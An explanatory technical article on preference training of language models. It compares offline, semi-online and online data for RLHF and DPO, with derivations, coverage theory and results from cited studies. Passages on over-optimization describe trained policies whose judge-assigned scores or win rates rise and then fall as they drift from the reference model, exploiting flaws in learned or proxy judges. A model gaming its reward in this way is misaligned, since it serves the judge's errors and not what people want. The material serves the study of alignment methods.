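# Online and offline preference data in language model alignment: performance, compute cost and cheaper judges

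## Preference data and the ways of collecting it

Preference training is a late stage in developing a language model. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its knowledge and fluency, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions by imitating example answers. Neither step teaches the model much about which of two passable answers people would prefer. Preference training adds this information through comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like it more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers use it to shape a model's tone and format, make it more helpful, and train it to refuse harmful requests. This makes it one of the main practical tools of AI alignment, the effort to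 get AI systems to behave as people intend.

A developer can collect comparisons between responses once and train the model on that fixed set, which is called offline training. Alternatively, the model can write new responses as it learns, and a judge can compare them during training. The fullest form of this is called online training. The choice affects how good the final model is and how much computing the run needs. It also limits who can judge, because people cannot compare responses fast enough to keep up with a training run.

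### From a pair to a training goal

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The label is relative. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often better than the rejected one without being correct. A pair can still be useful when both responses are wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training usually uses only which response they preferred.

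Learning from such labels requires some account of how a judge chooses. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the judge picks the higher-scoring one more often, though not always:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability. The model is a fairly rough approximation. It puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as real judges sometimes do.

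Given scores, the obvious goal would be a model whose responses score as high as possible. In practice developers add a brake. Call the model in training the policy, $\pi_\theta$: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. Call a frozen copy, usually the starting model, the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is then

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

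The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is multiplied by a constant β and subtracted from the reward as a penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. Learned scores are accurate only for text similar to the scorer's training data, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

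### The route through a reward model

The older method for this objective first trains a reward model, a judge that gives each response a numerical score. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

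In early RLHF that algorithm was normally proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method from 2017. A second network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between that prediction and the actual result is the advantage, and PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so PPO commonly takes a few gradient steps on each batch, and by the later steps the policy differs from the copy that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops using a batch to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by more than 20%.

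Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, drops the value function to save memory. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value function's prediction. If four attempts at a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but some later variants leave that out. When all the attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO became the common choice for training reasoning models.

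Both algorithms need the policy, or a very recent copy of it, to write text throughout the run.

### The direct route

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any given reward function, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

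$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution, reweighted toward responses with high reward. The objective for a single prompt equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

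The formula is no use for direct calculation, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\ell^*(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of the response: divide its probability under the ideal policy by its probability under the reference model, and take the logarithm.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in both scores, so it cancels. What remains is an expression for the judge's choice that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else. Put the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

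$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio, computed with the policy being trained instead of the ideal policy, and the average is taken over the preference pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the prediction is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. The policy has therefore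 learned a little from this pair. The gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 5 to about 30 for the prediction to reach 95%.

The update shrinks as the prediction improves. Each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability that the policy still gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.50 at the start and 0.38 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

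The loss also does not measure whether the chosen response has become more or less probable. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response is now less than a fiftieth as probable as it was. Lambert describes this pattern in real DPO runs, where the probabilities of both responses fall and that of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses that no judge has compared.

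### Who wrote the responses, and when

The DPO loss does not depend on where a preference pair came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as one of the method's advantages because it allows training on responses that another model wrote. A developer who uses DPO can therefore decide separately who writes the responses and when.

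The source of the responses in preference data varies a lot. UltraFeedback, the dataset that set off the wide adoption of DPO in 2023, contains responses from a pool of different models. For Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the policy wrote neither. In other cases the policy writes both responses, or only one. In SPIN, a method described in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024), the chosen response comes from an existing fine-tuning dataset and the rejected one from the policy.

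Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range from online to offline training with a single number, the refresh interval $s$. One copy of the model trains while another generates responses, and the generating copy receives the current weights every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$, in which case the generating copy gets its weights only once, before training begins. They call anything in between semi-online training, and tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. Iterative DPO, an older and coarser version of the same idea, trains on an entire dataset, uses the resulting model to generate a new one, and repeats.

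The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a well-known 2024 method that uses DPO with online data. At each training iteration, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss applies to the new pair.

| Who wrote the responses | Before training (offline) | Every so many updates (iterative, semi-online) | At every update (online) |
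|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | The DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues: the reference model writes two responses per prompt, people label them, then training starts | The runs of Lanchantin and colleagues with $s$ = 5, 10 or 100 | Online AI feedback |
| Other models or people | UltraFeedback | Little reason to wait | Little reason to wait |

The lower right of the table is nearly empty because an outside model does not change while the policy learns, so its responses will be much the same whether it writes them in advance or halfway through the run.

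The top left cell, which readers most often overlook, is for offline data generated by the starting model itself. When that model writes all the pairs in advance, they match the policy exactly at the first update. Each update then changes the policy, so the pairs can match it less and less as training continues. The offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues belong in this cell. Their comparison is informative because the same starting model writes the first responses in every run, and the runs differ in how often the model generating the responses is updated to match the policy. Comparing UltraFeedback with a fully online run would change both which model wrote the responses and when they were written, so either could explain a difference in the results.

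In reinforcement learning, a sample is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and off-policy if anything else did, including an older checkpoint. Work on preference data often uses "on-policy" more loosely. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) call a response on-policy if it comes from either the current policy or the starting model, and they note in a footnote that reinforcement learning defines the term differently. In their main comparison, the "on-policy" pairs come from the starting model and the "off-policy" pairs come from UltraFeedback. The same reward model ranks the responses in both sets, so the comparison isolates the effect of who writes the responses. It doesn't test how often to refresh them, because both sets are offline.

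The same paper names DPO as a notable example of off-policy training, although in Rafailov and colleagues' recipe the reference model writes the responses, which would make them on-policy by the paper's own definition. The confusion is understandable, because Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than generate and label new responses, and many users of DPO went on to do so. For cases where the model behind a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch. Lambert uses "on-policy" even more loosely, to mean preference data from the current family of models. A claim that on-policy data works better can thus refer to several things, and the only way to tell which is to check which copy of the model wrote the responses.

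### Why the judge became a machine

Preference labels originally came from people, who produce them slowly. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches serve largely for calibration, and much of their data is discarded. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, went through 14 such rounds of collection. This schedule suits iterative training with long gaps between data refreshes, but it is too slow for anything close to online training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates on general instructions, which would have taken almost 29 years with one weekly delivery per update.

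Language model judgements are also cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. In 2022, Anthropic showed with its Constitutional AI method that a language model could compare responses if given a written list of principles to apply. Today the judge inside a training loop is almost always automatic, whether it is a reward model, a prompted language model or a rule such as a check against a known answer.

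In online training, human judgement often enters before the policy is trained, through a reward model fitted to human labels. The run may then make many thousands of comparisons without new human labels. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* classes standard RLHF as online training, which is right by the usual definition because the policy's responses and their scores are both new at each step. But in the standard recipe, the human labels behind those scores are collected before the run, as they are in an offline dataset.

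## The distribution shift left by a fixed dataset

As training changes the policy, the response pairs in a fixed dataset match its outputs less and less, even if the starting model generated all of them. This mismatch between the distribution of examples a model learns from and the one it operates on is called distribution shift.

Response length is one way a policy can drift away from its dataset. Suppose the answers in the dataset run from 100 to 300 words and the judge usually prefers the longer one. Each update makes longer answers more probable. Because all responses share the same network weights, it can also raise the probability of 500-word answers, which aren't in the data, until the policy writes them routinely. A judge might find them padded, but no pair compares a 500-word answer with a 300-word one, so the dataset can't correct the policy. Another pass over the data pushes the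 policy further toward long answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how well the length of a response alone predicts the log-ratio that a DPO-trained model gives it. Length was a much better predictor in small models than in large ones.

If other models wrote the dataset's responses, the mismatch exists from the first update. Fixed datasets can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the policy. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes changes in the group of users, in their prompts and in their preferences. New samples from the policy can remove the shift in responses, but they don't address these other changes.

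### How little the loss rules out

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, so very different policies can minimize it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset holds one pair, in which A beats B. The loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, and the rest can be split between A and C in almost any proportion. A policy that writes C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly. The original objective would exclude that policy, because giving any probability to C makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

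A real dataset has many more pairs, but the number of possible responses is even larger. Rafailov and colleagues proved that infinitely many policies can minimise the loss, for instance when some preferences conflict, and that some of these policies give probability to responses outside the data. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

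DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so it's fair to ask where the penalty went. Write $\rho$ for the gap $\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)$. Near $\rho = 0$, the loss on one pair is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta\rho}{2} \;+\; \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

The middle term favours a wider gap and the last term limits it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain when the last term acts as a KL penalty. The average gradient of $\rho^2$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence if the current policy generated both responses. The KL divergence is an average over the current policy's responses, but the dataset contains only responses that the reference model generated earlier. The two directions therefore separate as the policy moves away from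 the reference model, and the last term stops acting as a KL penalty when one is most needed. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients nearly agreed when β was large. When β was small, which lets the policy move further, the agreement fell quickly and could become negative.

Moving away from the dataset can be useful, since a policy that could only reproduce its data would never improve on it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and still gives probability to the best response, which the dataset lacks. This works because rewards here depend on a few known features of a response, and the dataset covers those features well. Without these conditions, moving away from the dataset can favour bad responses.

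### Over-optimization without a reward model

In standard RLHF, over-optimization means the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but quality declines in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

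For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. This is because a policy can fit every pair and still write mostly C, as in the three-response example. Pythia models are small and old by current standards, and the larger ones were less prone to the problem, so the timing of the peak may differ in a modern system. The training loss is probably still a poor guide to the win rate there, because that follows from the form of the loss.

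### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the responses from a sampler $\mu$ represent those that the ideal policy $\pi^*$ would write. In its simplest form it is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$C = \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A value of 1 means the sampler and the ideal policy match perfectly. A large value means the ideal policy gives some response much more often than the sampler, which hardly ever produces it.

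Suppose the ideal policy gives a good answer a probability of 0.9 and the starting model gives it 0.01, a ratio of 90. A hundred samples from the starting model contain about one good answer, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. If one update raises the probability to 0.2, the ratio falls to 4.5 and a hundred new samples contain about 20 good answers. The policy can learn to favour the good answer only from a pair that contains both that answer and a worse one. About 2 of 100 pairs from the starting model do, compared with 32 of 100 from the updated one. With a fixed dataset from the starting model, the ratio stays at 90 however long training lasts.

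### Why online methods need less coverage

Song and colleagues use two conditions on this ratio to compare DPO with online RLHF. Global coverage requires $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to stay below a constant for every policy $\pi$ and every response. Partial coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

They prove that DPO needs global coverage. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. If DPO learns the rewards of A and B almost perfectly, but each is too low by 0.01, then with β at 0.1 both log-ratios fall by 0.1, and A and B each get about 90% of the probability they should have. The remaining 10% or so goes to C, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, where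 the equal errors cancel.

Online RLHF avoids the problem because it computes the penalty on responses that the policy has just written. If the policy starts to write response C, the penalty rises at once. Suppose all the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the average reward by at most $2R'$. A policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$ would do worse on the objective than the reference model, so it can't be the optimum, and the data only needs to cover policies within that limit. For both DPO and online RLHF, the shortfall from the ideal policy is at most of order $\sqrt{e}$ times a coverage constant, where $e$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data. DPO's bound uses the global constant, while RLHF's uses the partial one, which is never larger.

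The guarantee for RLHF can still be weak. With $R' = 1$ and β = 0.1, the limit is a KL divergence of 20, which allows a policy that always gives the same response, even if the reference model gives that response a probability of only one in 485 million. There is also some evidence that coverage is not the main reason for the gap in practice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, experiments by Tang and colleagues in 2024 found that coverage could not convincingly explain it.

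The proof suggests a repair that needs no new preference labels. DPO lacks a KL penalty on the policy's current responses, and measuring a response's log-ratio doesn't require anyone to judge it. In Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), each update combines the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs with a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but it uses more compute than offline DPO because it has to generate these responses.

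On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The gains were smaller for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose from 28.4% under DPO to 30.7%. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, it scored 8.09 with HyPO, 7.75 with DPO and 8.10 before preference training, so HyPO avoided the drop seen with DPO but didn't improve on the starting model. HyPO also performed worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's separate reward model may generalise better, an effect their theory doesn't include.

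### How quickly fresh pairs improve coverage

HyPO's new responses restrain the policy but don't show which response is better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which a judge also labels the new responses. Its on-policy DPO is a form of iterative DPO in which each round trains on a new batch of pairs from the current policy.

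The analysis uses linear softmax policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that describe a prompt and response, and training learns the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Kim and colleagues assume that the ideal policy has this form, that its weights $\theta^*$ lie within a known distance $R$ of the starting weights, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The error ε is the distance between the learned weights and $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues measure coverage on features instead of whole responses, so the starting model doesn't need to have generated the ideal response, as long as its responses vary enough in the features that matter.

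After a round with $n$ pairs, the squared error is proportional to $C(r)/n$, where $r$ is the error before the round and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage at that distance from the ideal policy. A smaller error improves coverage, which reduces the next error further. With fixed data the coverage never improves, so in the worst case an offline learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ is the coverage at distance $R$. For on-policy DPO, the part of this number that depends on coverage is only about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

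At ε = 0.1, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is 2.3. Multiplying both by a $C$ of 1,000 gives 100,000 pairs offline and 2,300 on-policy. The full on-policy total is the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term remains, though $C$ no longer multiplies it. In one of the worst cases that Kim and colleagues construct, $C$ grows roughly as $e^R$, so a $C$ of 1,000 corresponds to an $R$ of about 7. The larger term is then about 4,800 pairs, a twentieth of the offline figure. These numbers aren't forecasts, because they omit large constants and describe an unusually bad starting model. Both regimes also need roughly the first $C$ pairs, since the policy can't learn much about good answers until some appear.

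Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that removes the dependence on $C$. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed sampler, designed in advance so that its responses vary in every direction of the feature space. The designed half gives the first round's policy good coverage, so training needs only one more round, with a batch size of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$. Designing the sampler requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, and open-ended text has far too many for this to be practical. Kim and colleagues' experiments instead test on-policy DPO and related methods.

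In the first experiment, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters wrote two summaries of each Reddit post, and a larger reward model labelled them. On-policy DPO repeated this for five rounds, while the offline version trained for five passes on the first round's pairs. Across five runs, the on-policy models improved much more, while the offline models levelled off early and then declined. Both versions began with pairs written by the same starting model, but the on-policy runs trained on about five times as many distinct pairs, so using pairs from the current model may not explain the whole difference.

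The second experiment trained Llama 3 8B for general conversation:

| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | ARC Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 53.6 | 63.5 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 54.9 | 64.2 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 55.5 | 64.5 |

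On-policy training overtook offline training in the second round on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO remained ahead on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on the science questions in ARC Challenge. The advantage of on-policy training is clearest in the open-ended writing that preference training targets.

The theory assumes that a network's features stay fixed during training and that the network can represent the ideal policy. In these runs the features change, and nobody can be sure that the network can represent that policy. The theory also assumes an exact judge, which matters even more. If the judge makes systematic errors, on-policy DPO converges to the judge's preferences, including those errors.

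Exact labels can also violate Bradley-Terry when they come from several people. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one judge ranks three responses C, A, B, another B, C, A, and a third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each judge's are consistent. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drop the Bradley-Terry assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* and prove that such cycles can make a loop oscillate forever if its updates are aggressive and nearly all its data come from the current policy. Even with consistent preferences, such a loop can collapse onto a few responses. Fresh data alone do not guarantee stability, although some settings do.

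### Reweighting old pairs

A developer who can't afford new samples might try to correct the old ones. Importance sampling is the standard statistical tool: give more weight to examples that the current distribution would produce more often, and less to the others. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

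If the reference model generated the pairs and could have generated any response the policy generates, the weighted loss on those old pairs equals the on-policy loss on average, so estimating the on-policy loss requires no new text or labels.

In practice a few pairs can dominate the average, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens and small changes compound. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. *VESPO* (2026) describes the variance of such weights as growing exponentially with response length. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights, which controls the variance but makes the average inexact. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO weight each token separately. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) finds a similar trade-off there, with low variance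 but weights that leave out how the probability of the preceding text has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the capped version on Llama 3.2 3B. In a summarization task with a weak KL penalty, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the capped version kept improving or held steady. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the capped version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the difference was half a percentage point.

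Part of the benefit seems to come from stopping early. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Once the log-ratios fall to −4 and −9, the weight is about two in a million, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the ratios fell during training, so fewer pairs affected the policy over time. This prevents damage, but the new responses that the policy now writes are still unjudged.

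A reward model trained on old pairs has the same problem. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting model's responses generally won't be the best fit to the current policy's, even with unlimited data. They periodically retrain the reward model on the original labels with importance weights, a method that beat standard PPO and DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks. Their bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the starting model.

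### Checks on a dataset before training

The cheapest check is how probable the dataset's responses are under the starting model. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a response of $m$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half, and a perplexity of 6 means one sixth. These values are hard to interpret alone, but a developer can compare them with the perplexity of the model's own responses to the same prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses. If the model's own responses average 2 and the chosen ones average 6, the dataset consists largely of text that the model would rarely write.

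Some developers turn this check into a filter. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that read images, keeps a pair only if both responses have low enough perplexity and the difference between their log-probabilities falls within a set range. A strict filter may discard the good answer with a starting probability of 0.01, which is unusual for the model but is the answer the policy most needs to learn. Low perplexity isn't a sign of quality either, since repetitive text often has very low perplexity.

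The developer can also check how much the model's own samples overlap with the dataset, by sampling many responses to a few hundred of its prompts and counting how many resemble the chosen ones. Long texts almost never match word for word, so the comparison should use final answers, format, length or a judge's rating. Rare responses require many samples per prompt. A response with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 37% of batches of 100, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer should also look for common kinds of response that the dataset lacks, because no preference pair will restrain the policy there.

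The last check needs a short trial run. At intervals, the developer samples responses from the policy, averages their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence, and has a judge compare them with the starting model's responses. The samples must be new because the average log-ratio on the dataset's own responses can fall even as the policy moves far away. A KL divergence that keeps rising after the win rate has stopped rising is the warning sign. No single value shows that the policy has moved too far, since the KL divergence depends on the task and the length of the responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the weighted runs settled at about 30 on summaries.

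## Why fresh samples help when no new human judgement is added

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from human comparisons collected before the run, and DPO can train directly on those same comparisons. Online training uses a lot of compute to generate and score new responses, but it adds no new human judgements. It still usually produces a better policy than offline DPO, and the reason isn't obvious.

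Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain the difficulty with the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Call people's preferences $H$, the recorded comparisons $D$, and the labels that the reward model gives to new responses $L$. The reward model has access to $H$ only through $D$, so

$$I(H; L) \le I(H; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The labels can lose information about what people want, but they can't add any. Writing new responses doesn't add any either, because the policy that writes them has learned only from the comparisons and the starting model, and DPO has both. Sampling isn't even necessary in principle, since the reward function and the reference model together determine the ideal policy.

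It is puzzling that a judge trained only on the pairs used for DPO should help at all. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learning chess gets new information from every game because the rules determine who won. A judge with information beyond the dataset, such as a person or a much stronger language model, also adds information with each new label. Kim and colleagues assume an exact judge of this kind in their proof that on-policy DPO converges quickly.

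### A controlled comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this case in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They trained a gold judge with 11 billion parameters on the original labels, then used it in place of people to relabel every pair. In the offline runs, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they trained a proxy judge of the same size as the policy on those pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy at every update. Both kinds of run therefore used the same gold judgements.

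Both regimes also used the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO. The IPO loss is $(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $\rho$ is again the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Online training needs more compute, but Tang and colleagues compared the two methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not equal compute. At many checkpoints, they measured this divergence and how often the gold judge preferred the policy's responses to those of a fixed, strong policy. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, so the tuning favoured the offline runs.

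In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. This doesn't show that online training is better for a given amount of compute, because policies can use very different amounts of compute to reach the same KL divergence.

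### Varied data, better data, another loss and larger models

Online training may do better only because its data is more varied, since the responses come from a long series of policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy judge's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences, so shuffling them changes only when the policy sees each pair. Randomly ordered pairs were little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't need to come from exactly the current policy, but heavier shuffling lowered performance substantially.

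Tang and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the offline responses were too poor. They had the final policy from an online run write both responses to each prompt and the gold judge label them. The responses were better than those in the original dataset, and the labels were better than the proxy judge's, but training the starting model on these pairs raised its win rate only slightly. The starting model rarely writes such responses, so comparing two of them probably does little to improve the ones it does write.

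Results from other mixtures also suggest that preference data works better when it includes responses close to the starting model's. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from step 800 of an online run worked much better than pairs from steps 800 and 4,000, although both kinds offered a clear contrast. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, and its responses were close to the starting model's because that model had been fine-tuned on them.

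Changing the loss function affected the explanation for the gap more than the gap itself. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with "best-of-2", which imitates the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as the online run. A likely reason is that imitation makes a good response more probable whenever it appears in training, while a contrastive loss such as IPO can reduce the probability of both responses in a pair.

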